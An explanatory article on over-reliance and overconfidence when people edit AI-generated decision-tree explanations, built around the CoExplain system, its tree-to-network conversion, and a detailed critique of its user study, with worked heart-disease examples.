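# Over-reliance and overconfidence when people edit AI-generated explanations

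## Editing an AI system's explanation and the two ways it goes wrong

An editable explanation is an account of an AI system's reasoning that users can rewrite to change the system's later output. It is part of explainable AI (XAI), the field that tries to show people how a system reaches its decisions. Editing lets people who know a subject but cannot program add their knowledge to the system directly. It can go wrong through overconfidence, when users add rules based on knowledge they overrate, or through over-reliance, when they accept the AI's proposed changes without checking them and let wrong ones through. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Editable XAI*, name both as risks of having people and an AI system edit the same explanation.

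In an invented example, a clinic uses an AI system to rate patients' risk of heart disease as high or low. The system's explanation is a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions, each about one attribute of the patient, in which every answer leads to another question or to a final rating. The first of this tree's two questions is whether the patient is over 50. If not, the rating is low. If so, the second question is whether the patient's resting blood pressure is 150 or more. If it is, the rating is high; otherwise, it is low. Here 150 is a threshold, the value at which the answer changes. A user who thinks 150 is too high changes it to 130.

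After the edit, every patient over 50 with a reading of at least 130 but below 150 gets a high rating instead of a low one. If 1,000 patients over 50 come through in the following year and 300 of them have readings in that range, the edit changes 300 ratings. Overruling the system for a single patient with a reading of 140 would have changed only that patient's rating, and the next patient with 140 would still have got a low one. The edit corrects the ratings of those among the 300 who turn out to have heart disease and makes the other ratings wrong. Whether 130 is an improvement depends on the balance between the two, which the user cannot see from the tree.

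### What an edit changes

Most explanations of AI decisions are read-only. The user can study the tree and override the system for individual patients, but can't change the tree's threshold of 150. Some explanations are interactive and let the user ask questions, such as what rating the same patient would get with a lower reading. Chen and colleagues point out that these typically leave the underlying reasoning unchanged.

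An older way to correct a model is to relabel individual cases and retrain it on them. Chen and colleagues call such corrections local because users have to go through examples one by one, which makes it hard to spot a mistake that runs through the whole model. An edit to a rule deals with the whole pattern at once, but a bad edit does damage across the same range of cases.

An edit that changes the model also differs from one that changes only the text. Many systems make their predictions with a neural network, which computes its output through layers of weighted sums that people cannot read directly. The decision tree on the screen is a simplified copy of that network. If the user changes 150 to 130 in the copy and nothing passes back to the network, the screen shows 130, but the network still gives a low rating to a 55-year-old with a reading of 140. The explanation has lost fidelity,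 meaning that it matches the model's behavior less closely, and the user has every reason to think the problem is solved. With an editable explanation, the change has to reach the model. CoExplain, a system built by Chen and colleagues, does this by converting the user's tree into a neural network with the same logic.

The AI can also propose edits. After the user types 130, it might suggest changing the threshold to 138, or changing the tree's structure to check cholesterol before blood pressure. The user can accept, alter or reject each suggestion.

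### Right and wrong suggestions, accepted and rejected

The terms for these choices come from studies of advice, in which a person typically answers a question, sees the AI's answer and decides whether to switch. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 such studies and defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. When these terms are applied to editing, the advice is a suggested change to the explanation, and four outcomes are possible.

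| | User accepts the suggestion | User rejects the suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate self-reliance |

Each row gives one error rate. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong suggestions that people accept. The under-reliance rate is the share of right suggestions that they reject.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the AI makes 50 suggestions, 40 right and 10 wrong. One user accepts 34 of the right ones and 6 of the wrong ones, which gives an over-reliance rate of 60% and an under-reliance rate of 15%. A second user accepts all 40 right suggestions and none of the wrong ones, so both rates are zero. Both users accepted 80% of the suggestions. This is why Raees and Papangelis hold that how often people agree with an AI cannot show whether their reliance was appropriate. The same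 limit applies to the one acceptance figure in the CoExplain study, 89.74% of suggested edits, because Chen and colleagues do not split it into right and wrong suggestions.

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) measured both errors in people taking AI advice. Medical doctors each diagnosed 30 synthetic patients from lists of symptoms. For each patient, the doctor gave a diagnosis, saw a simulated AI's prediction, gave a final diagnosis, learned the correct answer and then rated their trust in the AI. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. These group rates show that the balance between the two errors shifts with trust, but they do not establish that any single doctor made both.

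Srinivasan and Thomason counted only cases in which the doctor's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. This makes sense because when the two agree from the start, nobody can tell whether the person followed the AI or kept their own answer. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore leaves reliance undefined for such cases. Editing partly removes this difficulty, because a suggested change always differs from the tree the user has in front of them. But the user doesn't necessarily hold a contrary view. Someone who accepts 138 may have typed 130 only as a guess.

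Deciding which row of the table a suggestion belongs in is harder for editing than for advice, because a diagnosis is right or wrong for one patient, while an edit can affect many. For example, moving the cut-off from 130 to 138 returns everyone over 50 with a reading from 130 to 137 to a low rating, which is correct for the healthy patients and wrong for the sick ones. The suggestion can be right only on balance for a stated group of patients, and it may be right for one clinic's patients and wrong for another's.

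When an explanation is prose, there may be no answer to check it against. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, studied 47 people who wrote short analytical and creative responses to a story, with AI suggestions for at least one of their two tasks. They measured how much of the suggested wording, structure and tone ended up in the responses, which they call adoption. They distinguish adoption from over-reliance because a writer may want to use good material, and because they had checked the suggestions for errors beforehand. Similarly, a user who accepts an AI's rewording of a reasoning step has adopted it, and this becomes over-reliance if the new step is wrong.

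### Belief about oneself and behaviour toward the AI

Overconfidence is a belief, so it has no cell in the table. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, gives the usual test. People are well calibrated if about 70% of the judgments they hold with 70% confidence are correct, and overconfident if their confidence exceeds their accuracy. A user who is 90% sure that 130 is the better cut-off, but is right about such matters only half the time, is overconfident whether or not anyone acts on that belief.

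Trust is also an attitude, but toward the AI. Raees and Papangelis distinguish it from reliance, which an observer can see. A person may have little trust in a system and still have to use it. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the actual chance that the AI is right on the case at hand. If the clinic's system learned mostly from men over 60, a user with calibrated trust would accept its suggestions about that group more readily than its suggestions about younger women. A fixed level of trust would be too high for some suggestions and too low for others, even if it were sensible on average.

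The opposite of over-reliance is under-reliance, and overconfidence is only one of its possible causes. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, found that people who overestimated their own performance relied too little on AI advice. In the same study, however, accurate self-assessment did not guarantee the best use of advice, and participants who underestimated themselves used it more appropriately. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) adds that people can also reject good advice because they underrate the system, however they rate themselves, so a rejected suggestion is weak evidence of overconfidence.

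Overconfidence can also do harm when there is no suggestion to reject. The user in the example changed 150 to 130 unprompted. If 130 is wrong, the model is worse for every later patient in the band, but neither error rate changes. This case rarely arises in studies of advice, because participants respond to an AI's answer rather than write its rules.

People who rely on an AI can also overestimate their own performance. Koch describes two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, with 246 and 452 participants, on logic problems in the style of the American law-school admission test. In the first, people who used a language model scored about 3 points above a baseline but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. The participants were answering questions, not editing explanations. An editor could plausibly make the same mistake by accepting a series of suggestions, seeing the tree's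 accuracy rise and crediting the gain to their own knowledge of medicine.

The same person can hold to an unwarranted belief and defer to the AI within the same hour. C15, a participant in the CoExplain study by Chen and colleagues, shows both tendencies. On a house-price task, the AI kept dropping the age of the house from C15's rules, and C15 concluded that "maybe I should just follow the AI and see". Elsewhere, C15 described tightening the limits on the AI's changes so that it would keep using an attribute C15 believed in. We cannot tell whether C15 was wrong in either case, because the paper does not report whether the AI was right on those points. Another participant, C26, trusted their own judgment in familiar areas such as house prices and welcomed help where they knew less. C26's trust would be well calibrated if their judgment was in fact more accurate in the areas they knew.

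Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, recorded errors of both kinds among the same people. Nine teams of experienced trivia players wrote down an answer, saw the answers of two AI teammates with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Wrong AI answers misled teams in 1.7% of cases, and teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to take up a correct one. This under-reliance rose to 64.5% when one AI teammate repeated the team's own wrong answer. In those cases the players turned down a correct AI answer while giving weight to the AI that agreed with them. The tournaments involved no editing, but the pattern suggests that editing could carry a similar hazard. If a suggestion adjusts other parts of the tree and leaves a mistaken 130 untouched, the user could take it as a second opinion in favour of 130.

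One reliance error can also be more serious than the other. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) treats over-reliance as the more serious error in health care, because a health worker who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose, whereas caution is usually safe. This reasoning holds for single pieces of advice but applies poorly to editing, because rejecting a suggestion leaves the existing rule in force, and a wrong rule keeps misrating patients until somebody changes it.

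### The claim that visible reasoning helps

Chen and colleagues argue that an editable explanation can alleviate overconfidence and over-reliance but "cannot resolve them entirely". In their view, it helps because the user and the AI work on the same tree, so the AI can use the data to adjust a poorly chosen cut-off, and the user can see which questions the AI proposes to move or delete. The blood-pressure example makes this plausible. A colleague looking at the screen can notice that the threshold is now 130 and ask why, but nothing in the tree can establish whether 130 is correct.

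The claim comes from the discussion at the end of Chen and colleagues' paper and is not a measured result. Their experiment, with 43 participants, recorded how well people predicted the AI's output, how accurate the edited models were, how far the rules were from a reference set, how much people edited and how they rated the system. None of these measures compares participants' confidence in a rule with its accuracy or counts how many wrong suggestions they accepted. Chen and colleagues support the existence of the two failures by citing earlier research on how people take AI advice, in which each choice a participant makes settles only one decision.

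## How a user's edit changes the model: the CoExplain system and its study

Chen and colleagues gave CoExplain three modes that connect the neural network, which makes the predictions, to the decision tree on the screen. In Read mode, users view a tree that the system generates from the network. In Write mode, users write a tree and the system converts it into the network. In Enhance mode, the AI retrains that network and proposes changes to the tree. Users don't see the network, and the one participant who asked about it was surprised to learn how it related to his rules.

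### Read: a tree that copies the network

In Read mode, Chen and colleagues first train the network on past cases with known outcomes, then train a decision tree to reproduce the network's predictions, a technique called distillation. They don't use the outcomes to train the tree. If the network gives a low rating to a 62-year-old who had heart disease, the tree should too, because a faithful explanation reproduces the network's mistakes.

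The copy also adds a few mistakes of its own. In the user study, the tree and network agreed on 97.5% of cases in a task about incomes, 96.8% in one about house prices and 96.53% in one about heart disease. At the heart disease rate, the tree and network would rate about 35 of every 1,000 patients differently. A user who edits the tree to fix one of those 35 ratings may be correcting a mistake the network never made. Chen and colleagues found almost no link between fidelity and the results of people's edits, but fidelity was high throughout, so this is weak evidence about explanations that fit their models badly.

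### Write: turning the user's tree into a network

Write mode works in the opposite direction. The clinic's tree, which tests for age over 50 and for blood pressure, is small enough to convert by hand. The user has changed the blood-pressure cut-off from 150 to 130, and the patient is 55 with a reading of 140.

The network's first layer has two neurons for each test, one for "yes" and one for "no". A neuron computes a single number from a weighted sum of its inputs. For the blood-pressure test, the "yes" neuron computes the reading minus 130 and outputs 1 if the result is zero or more. The "no" neuron computes 130 minus the reading and outputs 1 if the result is above zero. For a reading of 140, the results are 10 and −10, so the outputs are 1 and 0.

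The next layer combines the test results along each path through the tree. The path to a high rating requires both "over 50" and "130 or more". CoExplain computes this AND as max(0, p + q − 1), where p and q are the outputs of the two neurons. If both are 1, the result is 1; otherwise it is 0. The path for patients who are not over 50 has only one test, so that test's result passes through unchanged.

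The last layer has one neuron for each rating. Two paths lead to a low rating and either is enough, so CoExplain combines them with OR, which it computes as their sum, capped at 1. For this patient, the whole calculation looks like this before and after the edit:

| Neuron | Cut-off 150 | Cut-off 130 |
|---|---|---|
| Over 50 | 1 | 1 |
| Not over 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Reading at or above the cut-off | 0 | 1 |
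| Reading below the cut-off | 1 | 0 |
| Over 50 AND at or above the cut-off | max(0, 1 + 0 − 1) = 0 | max(0, 1 + 1 − 1) = 1 |
| Over 50 AND below the cut-off | max(0, 1 + 1 − 1) = 1 | max(0, 1 + 0 − 1) = 0 |
| High rating | 0 | 1 |
| Low rating | min(1, 0 + 1) = 1 | min(1, 0 + 0) = 0 |

The edit changed two numbers in the network (the copies of the cut-off in the "yes" and "no" neurons), and the rating rose from low to high. A structure edit, such as adding a test for cholesterol, would also add neurons and connections.

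Chen and colleagues describe one of these AND neurons inconsistently. They write that it joins two "at or above the cut-off" answers, but their formula uses the neuron for the first attribute being *below* its cut-off. The equations for the rest of the network fit the formula, so the error is probably in the text.

Chen and colleagues describe the conversion as exact, which is true as long as each neuron switches abruptly from 0 to 1. But abrupt switches interfere with training, as *Sparse tree-based initialization for neural networks* (2022) explains. Networks usually learn by gradient descent, which adjusts each number slightly in whichever direction reduces the error. If changing a cut-off from 130 to 130.1 changes no output, gradient descent has no direction in which to adjust it. CoExplain therefore replaces the switch with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1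 and equals 0.5 at the cut-off. Its value is about 0.73 one unit above the cut-off and 0.993 five units above.

The smoothing hardly matters for the 55-year-old with a reading of 140, for whom the high rating gets 0.993 and the low rating 0.007. But it changes the result for a patient aged 51 with a reading of exactly 130. The user's tree gives this patient a high rating. In the smoothed network, "over 50" has a value of 0.73 and "130 or more" a value of 0.5, so the high rating gets 0.73 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.23. The two paths to a low rating add up to 0.5, so the network gives a low rating, contrary to the user's rule, even before any retraining.

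How often this happens depends on the units. When age is measured in years and blood pressure in points, the blurred zone is only a few units wide. If a programmer first rescales both attributes to run from 0 to 1, as is common, no patient can be more than one unit from a cut-off, so every patient falls in the blurred zone. *Neural Random Forests* (2016), which converts trees with a similar S-shaped curve, includes a setting for the sharpness of the transition. *Sparse tree-based initialization* also has such settings, and warns that a very sharp curve brings back the original difficulty because it is flat almost everywhere. In CoExplain's printed equations, the weights on the attributes are 1 and −1, so the sharpness depends on the units.

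The formulas for AND and OR come from a branch of logic in which statements can be partly true. Li and Srikumar (2019), in *Augmenting Neural Networks with First-order Logic*, had used them to add rules to existing networks, and Chen and colleagues built on that work. In Li and Srikumar's method, a rule only adds a bonus to a neuron's input when its conditions hold, and a weight sets the size of the bonus. If the weight is very large, the network always follows the rule, but a small weight lets the network override it, which they wanted because a rule might be wrong. Human rules helped most when data were scarce. In a reading-comprehension test, one rule raised the score from 57.5 to 61.5 with a tenth of the training data, and from 75.7 to 77.4 with all of it. In CoExplain's Write mode, by contrast, the user's tree is the whole network, so nothing can override a bad cut-off until the user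 asks for an enhancement.

CoExplain also adds spare neurons with all their weights set to zero, so they do nothing until later training puts them to use. *Deep neural network initialization with decision trees* (2017), which CoExplain also builds on, includes spare capacity for the same purpose, so that training can correct inaccuracies in the tree. The trees in the study had at most four levels, which corresponds to a network of about 150 neurons. Chen and colleagues calculate that a tree with ten levels would need 20,460 neurons. A computer can easily handle that many, but such a tree can contain 1,023 tests, too many for any user to sensibly check.

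### Enhance: what the AI may change

A network built from the user's tree starts with only the user's knowledge, and Enhance mode then trains it on data. For threshold edits, CoExplain freezes everything in the network except the cut-offs, so a cut-off of 130 may become 138, but the tests and their order stay the same. For structure edits, it lets all the weights change, including those of the spare neurons, so the new tree may have different tests in a different order. The older "entropy nets" that *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) describes were also made by turning a tree into a network and smoothing it, but training then changed every layer except the first, which contains the tests.

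After training, the system distils a new tree and shows it beside the user's own, with a list of the insertions, updates and removals that differ between them. It shows each tree's accuracy on the training data below the tree. The user can accept all or part of the new tree.

Training aims to make a single number, the loss, as small as possible:

L = L_data + λ_b L_behaviour + λ_t L_topology

L_data is large when the network's predictions are far from the true outcomes. L_behaviour is large when the new tree's predictions differ from those of the user's tree. L_topology measures how much the two trees differ in structure. The weights λ_b and λ_t set how much L_behaviour and L_topology count relative to L_data.

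The measure of structure is tree edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and updates needed to turn one tree into the other. Changing 150 to 130 is one update. The distance does not reflect how many patients a change affects. That one update changed 300 ratings in the earlier example, but a new test that affected only three patients would add at least as much to the distance. A tree can therefore look almost the same as the user's and still give many patients a different rating, which is a good reason to have a separate term for behaviour.

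The distance between the two trees is a count of steps, which gradient descent cannot work on, so Chen and colleagues train a second model to estimate that distance using the network's weights. As printed, L_topology is the squared gap between the estimate and the actual distance. Minimising this gap would make the estimate accurate without making the trees more alike. To keep the AI close to the user's structure, as Chen and colleagues intend, the term would also have to penalise the distance itself. Their software presumably does this.

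Users control the two weights with sliders labelled Prediction Similarity and Structure Similarity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping the cut-off at 130 gives a data loss of 0.60 and a behaviour loss of 0.10, while moving it to 145 gives 0.50 and 0.30. If we ignore structure and set λ_b, the weight on behaviour loss, to 0.2, the total loss is 0.62 at 130 and 0.56 at 145, so the cut-off moves. If λ_b is 1, the totals are 0.70 and 0.80, so the cut-off stays at 130.

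This arithmetic is the same whether or not 130 was a good choice. If it was a bad one, a high setting limits how far the AI can use the data to correct it. A low setting lets the AI change the rule to fit the training data, which helps if those data resemble the clinic's patients and does harm if they do not. The right setting depends on how reliable the user's knowledge is compared with the data, which users have to judge for themselves. Participants moved the sliders both ways. C15 tightened the limits on the AI by setting both high, while C19 turned structure similarity down to its lowest setting to let the AI make changes freely.

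Locks are more selective. Locking a cut-off freezes both of its copies in the network, so training cannot move it. Protection is weaker during structure edits. Chen and colleagues found a complete freeze too restrictive for these edits because it could leave accuracy low, so they raise the penalty for changing protected rules. A protected blood-pressure test can still change if the gain on the data outweighs the penalty.

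### A study with a built-in disagreement

Chen and colleagues tested the system on 43 people from a university, aged 19 to 30, with backgrounds in 18 subjects. Fifteen saw a read-only tree, fourteen edited by hand with only an accuracy figure to guide them, and fourteen used CoExplain with its enhancements. All participants did the same three tasks, using four or five attributes to predict whether a person's income, a house's price or a patient's risk of heart disease was high or low.

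Chen and colleagues made sure that participants and the AI would disagree. They split the income and heart-disease data by gender, and the house data by whether the house was younger or older than 50 years. They used one part of each dataset, the guideline data, to produce a rule that they gave participants as background knowledge, and trained the AI on the other part, the pre-training data. They compare this rule to textbook knowledge that does not carry over directly to practice. They also warned participants that both the rule and the AI could be wrong.

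| | Read-only | Manual editing | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on pre-training data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Accuracy on guideline data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Edit distance from the guideline rule | 13.74 | 3.13 | 6.64 |
| Edit operations | none | 14.05 | 9.00 |
| Rounds of editing | none | 3.62 | 1.59 |
| Editing time in minutes | none | 7.18 | 3.36 |

Each model was most accurate on the data it was based on. The read-only model, trained on the pre-training data, was right about half the time on the guideline data. People who edited by hand moved their models closer to the guideline rule, and those models became 19 points less accurate on the pre-training data. CoExplain's enhancements recovered about 10 of those points, and its models also had the highest average accuracy on the guideline data.

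The results on guideline data are less certain than the others. Chen and colleagues ran up to 25 comparisons, so they counted a difference as significant only at p ≤ .002. The main effect of group on guideline accuracy did not meet that threshold, and the differences varied in size by task. The gaps between the editing groups and the read-only group are large on average, but a 4-point lead for CoExplain over manual editing could easily be due to chance.

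As with the clinic's cut-off, whether an edit counts as a mistake depends on which cases matter. If the averages in the table held for a clinic that treated patients of both genders, a CoExplain model would outperform the read-only one when more than about 26% of patients resembled the guideline data, and a manually edited model would do so when more than about 47% did. The study did not include such a mix, so neither group's edits were right or wrong overall.

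The distance from the guideline rule has a similar problem. Participants had that rule as a starting point, so anyone who copied it would score zero, the best possible result, without knowing anything about houses or hearts. A short distance shows that a model follows the guideline, which is right only for the data it came from.

CoExplain may not account for the whole difference in editing time, which was 7.18 minutes by hand and 3.36 minutes with the tool. The 14 manual editors appear to be the same people who took part in an earlier study that guided CoExplain's design, since both groups are labelled E1 to E14 and Chen and colleagues kept the earlier participants' predictions for the later analysis. Chen and colleagues asked those earlier participants to think aloud as they edited, which takes time, but describe no such instruction for the CoExplain group. If the manual editors did come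 from the earlier study, thinking aloud may explain part of the difference. It would also mean that participants were not randomly assigned to edit by hand or with CoExplain.

Chen and colleagues also compared editing with labelling, using the 460 cases in the heart-disease data. Retraining the AI directly on labelled cases matched CoExplain's results once 148 cases had labels, which would take a person about 16 minutes at 6.6 seconds each. The labels came from the guideline tree rather than a person, so the comparison measures how quickly each method passes on the guideline rule, including any errors in it.

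### Predicting a model that runs your own rules

Chen and colleagues tested understanding by forward simulation, in which people predict what the AI will output. Each task had 20 cases. In each, participants predicted the AI's rating without the tree, predicted it again with the tree in view, and then saw the AI's rating and the true answer. The figures are the percentages of correct predictions, first without the tree and then with it.

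| | Read-only | Manual editing | CoExplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 66.6, then 77.1 | 80.6, then 87.5 | 81.4, then 91.9 |
| House price | 61.6, then 61.9 | 82.5, then 89.6 | 80.6, then 87.6 |
| Heart disease | 60.5, then 74.4 | 89.2, then 92.8 | 84.4, then 93.9 |

The two editing groups did about equally well, and both did far better than the read-only group. They also rated their own understanding of the AI's decisions higher. On a scale from −3 to 3, manual editors averaged 1.69 and CoExplain users 1.36, compared with 0.31 for the read-only group.

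Chen and colleagues credit the generation effect, the finding that people remember information better when they produce it themselves than when they read it. The effect is well established. *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials* cites a meta-analysis of 86 studies that put it at 0.40 standard deviations. But it is much less reliable when one group produces the material and another reads it, which is how Chen and colleagues set up their comparison.

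Grudzien and Unsworth (2025), in *Investigating a mental effort explanation of the generation effect using pupillometry*, tested both arrangements with pairs of words. Participants had to fill in missing vowels in some of the words. When the same 41 people did both tasks, they recalled 54% of the words they had completed and 49% of those they had read. When 41 people only completed words and another 41 only read them, both groups recalled 56%, although the group that completed words had wider pupils, a sign of greater mental effort. Grudzien and Unsworth also cite an earlier analysis that put the generation effect at 0.50 standard deviations when the same people did both tasks and 0.28 when separate groups did them.

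The differences in the CoExplain study range from 0.87 to 2.01 standard deviations. Remembering word pairs and predicting an AI's ratings are different tasks, so the scales are not exactly comparable. Even so, an effect of about 0.28 is unlikely to explain differences that large.

A simpler explanation is that the groups were predicting different models. The editors predicted a model that ran rules they had written, often based on the guideline rule. As E13 put it, "I know the rule well because I created it." The read-only group predicted a model trained on other data, whose rules often clashed with the guideline they had just studied, and this would be harder with or without a generation effect. A fairer test would ask some participants to predict a model whose tree another participant had edited. Any advantage the editors still had over these readers would then come from having written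 the rules.

The read-only scores are also strangely low. The tree matched the network in about 97% of cases, so a person who followed it should have been right nearly every time. Yet on house prices, seeing the tree raised the score by only 0.3 points, to 61.9%, even though these participants had passed a screening test on reading such trees. Perhaps many of them entered the price they thought correct, or the one the guideline gave, although the instructions asked for the AI's prediction. If so, the low scores partly reflect disagreement with the AI rather than a failure to understand it.

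### C15's edits and the acceptance rate

Chen and colleagues give the full history of one participant, C15, on the income task. C15's first tree was 66.02% accurate on the data shown in the interface. The AI made four edits, which raised accuracy to 71.77%. C15 accepted them and made further changes that lowered accuracy to 68.64%, and the AI then raised it to 71.89%. C15 accepted this version too, and edited it again, which lowered accuracy to 71.77%. The AI's last version reached 73.77%, or 1,181 correct predictions, and C15 kept it as the final tree.

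All of the improvement in accuracy came from the AI's steps, which added 11 points in total, while C15's two rounds of changes lowered it by 3.25. This accuracy is measured on the training data, and the AI is trained to raise it, so these figures don't show that C15 should have left the tree alone after the first suggestion. C15's changes could have made the model better for people unlike those in that data. C15's history is also unusually long, at four rounds compared with an average of 1.59 for CoExplain users.

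The CoExplain group accepted the AI's edits 89.74% of the time, probably encouraged by the accuracy figures under the two trees. Someone who always chose the tree with the higher figure would accept almost every edit, and would be right to whenever the training data resembled the cases the model was meant for.

The acceptance rate limits how well participants can have done at rejecting wrong edits. They rejected 10.26% of the edits. If one edit in five was wrong, they accepted about half of the wrong ones even if every edit they rejected was wrong. But if only one in twenty was wrong, they could have rejected all of the wrong edits or none of them. To find out how many wrong edits they accepted, someone would have to score each suggested edit separately on the guideline data and the pre-training data.

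## Overconfidence: how limited knowledge becomes a fixed rule

Users can write a wrong rule on their own. Suppose the user who lowered the clinic's blood-pressure cut-off from 150 to 130 remembers five patients over age 50 with readings between those values, four of whom had heart disease. The new cut-off seems right to the user, but five patients are too few to support a rule, and the user may remember them because most fell ill. If only 90 of the 300 patients in that range turn out to have heart disease over the following year, the edit corrects 90 ratings and makes 210 correct ones wrong.

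After the edit, the accuracy figure below the tree may drop, or the AI may suggest moving the cut-off back to 145. Either could help the user notice a problem with the edit, but an overconfident user decides that the data must be unusual and locks the cut-off. The rule then applies even to kinds of patient the user has never met.

A lock can also lead to mistakes in other parts of the tree. When CoExplain retrains the cut-offs, it keeps a locked 130 fixed but can still move the age limit. Raising that limit from 50 to 56 would remove some of the false high ratings that 130 causes, but it would also give a low rating to a 53-year-old with a reading of 170, whom the original tree rated high. The user would see the AI propose an odd age limit, with nothing on the screen to connect it to 130.

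### Rules that make sense to the people who write them

Before building CoExplain, Chen and colleagues watched 14 people from a university build trees by hand in hour-long video calls. The tasks and guideline rules were the same as in the later experiment. The researchers asked participants for a rule they understood and agreed with, and told them to try to raise its accuracy, which they could see as they edited.

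The guideline rules were more accurate, but most participants preferred their own logic. E3 rejected the guideline because it didn't make sense to him. E2 reasoned that buyers want a bigger living room, and that extra bedrooms could make up for a small one. She saw a conflict between accuracy and logic: "the more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic." Even E5 followed the guideline because it matched her own reasoning.

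A rule that makes sense in general can be wrong at a particular point in a tree. R42, a participant in the later study who could only read the AI's tree, complained that more bedrooms led to a low price there "when logically it should be high". But if the tree has already split on living area, an extra bedroom means smaller rooms, and buyers may well pay less for those.

Participants could revise their trees after seeing real cases with the correct answers, and most did so several times. E2 lowered two cut-offs and then added the age of the house. E8 gave up on her rules after four rounds and wanted to try a different set, while E7 and E14 rebuilt theirs late in the process. Many still struggled to reach satisfactory accuracy, partly because a wrong rating for one house does not show which test in the tree caused it.

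Participants were much less sure of their numbers than of their logic. E11 wanted to know the normal resting blood pressure, and E7 had no idea what age should separate high earners from low ones. If a user chooses the wrong questions, the AI's threshold edits won't correct the mistake, because they don't change the tree's structure.

The participants' comments show that they kept a rule because it made sense to them, even when they could see that its accuracy was lower. None of this proves that they were overconfident, because Chen and colleagues did not measure confidence here either. E2 knew that she was giving up accuracy, and the instructions had asked for a rule she agreed with.

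### Weighing one's own knowledge against the data

In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) measured how people weigh their own knowledge against a system's feedback. Seven years before CoExplain, they warned that people who adjust a model may be over-confident in the first or over-reliant on the second. By feedback they meant scores for the model's performance, whereas CoExplain also suggests changes.

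Wu and colleagues showed 100 crowdworkers 56 words, one at a time, and asked whether each would help a computer tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Beside each word were ten snippets from reviews and the model's scores with and without the word. The researchers had made up the scores so that some agreed with common sense and others contradicted it. For example, the model supposedly scored 97 with "awful" and 51 without it, but 52 with "amazing" and 94 without it.

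This formula summarises the answers:

log-odds of "relevant" = −1.301 + 1.061 S + 3.464 P − 0.621 S × P

P is the strength of the word's positive or negative meaning, and S is how strongly the scores favour including it. Log-odds of zero mean an even chance. The weight on meaning is about three times the weight on the scores. If both scales have a maximum of 1, a neutral word with the strongest possible score in its favour has a 44% chance of a "relevant" answer, while a strongly emotional word has an 85% chance even with the strongest possible score against it. Participants took longer when the word's meaning and the scores favoured different answers, so they seem to have noticed the conflict before they decided.

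Overruling the scores was often sensible here. "Amazing" does help identify a positive review, the score against it was fictitious, and participants knew that the scores could be wrong. To test whether such choices damage a real model, Wu and colleagues gave the same kind of task to 25 people with training or experience in machine learning. This time, each person's choices changed a working classifier trained on 400 reviews, and the scores came from its actual performance on another 100. These participants weighed the two sources much as the earlier ones had.

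On average, participants removed about 28 of the 56 words, and the scores supported only half of those removals. The classifier's F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, rose from 0.767 to 0.807 on the 100 reviews used to calculate the scores, but fell from 0.774 to 0.763 on 2,500 other reviews. The fall was small enough to be chance, but the improvement that participants had seen on screen did not carry over to the other reviews, a problem known as overfitting.

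Wu and colleagues then ran 97,200 simulations with artificial users who followed the words' meaning, the scores or a mixture of both. They expected users who followed only one to do more harm than those who mixed them, but none of the three approaches had a reliable effect on average. The amount of data mattered more. Users' choices helped slightly when the model had 500 examples and hurt slightly when it had 5,000. By the same reasoning, a doctor's guess of 130 would be more useful in a new clinic with few records than in one with thousands.

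Manual editing in the CoExplain study showed that a fall in performance on one set of cases does not rule out a gain on the cases the user had in mind. Wu and colleagues tested their models on more reviews of the same kind, so their tests are less likely to have missed such a gain.

### An edited model agrees with its editor

After an edit, the AI's answers move closer to the user's, and users can mistake this for evidence that they were right. E13 noticed that the predictions changed to match the new rules and concluded, "It's like the AI 'thinks' how I do." C25 found that the AI's predictions matched his own and said, "I can trust AI's prediction." Chen and colleagues present these remarks as signs of growing confidence in the AI, but warn that it can reinforce incorrect reasoning when users lack knowledge of the subject.

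The value of agreement between a user and an AI depends on where the AI's answer comes from. In a made-up example, the user answers 100 yes-or-no questions with 70% accuracy and the AI answers them with 80% accuracy. If their errors are independent, both are right on 56 questions (0.7 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 6 (0.3 × 0.2). They agree on those 6 too, since each question has only one wrong answer. If the AI instead copies the user's rule, it agrees every time, even when the rule is wrong.

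| Out of 100 questions | Independent AI | AI that copies the user's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 70 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 30 |
| They disagree | 38 | 0 |
| Share of agreements that are right | 56 of 62, or 90% | 70 of 100, or 70% |

If an independent AI agreed with a user, the user would have good reason to be 90% sure of the answer. After the edit, the AI copies the user's judgment, so its agreement justifies only 70% confidence, the same as the user's judgment alone. The edit also removes the 38 disagreements. The independent AI was right in 24 of those, so it had flagged 24 of the user's 30 mistakes. The edited AI flags none of them, and its accuracy has dropped from 80% to 70%.

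E13's case is close to the right-hand column because the manual editors' models ran on the rules they had written. C25 used CoExplain's enhancements, so his model had also learned from data. If an AI copies the user on a random half of the questions and answers the rest independently, the two agree on 81 questions and are right on 63 of them, or 78%. Even without copying, the answers a user and a real system agree on may be right less often than the 90% in the table, because people and AI systems can find the same cases hard. If the AI is wrong on 12 of the user's 30 mistakes instead of 6, and still right on 80 questions overall, the answers they agree on are right 84% of the time.

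Participants in the CoExplain study saw the true answers, which gave them a better test than the AI's agreement. The remarks from C25 and E13 are too short to show whether they used them that way. In many workplaces, the true answers take longer to arrive. A clinic may wait years to learn which patients with a low rating develop heart disease, and until then the AI's agreement may be the only feedback the user gets.

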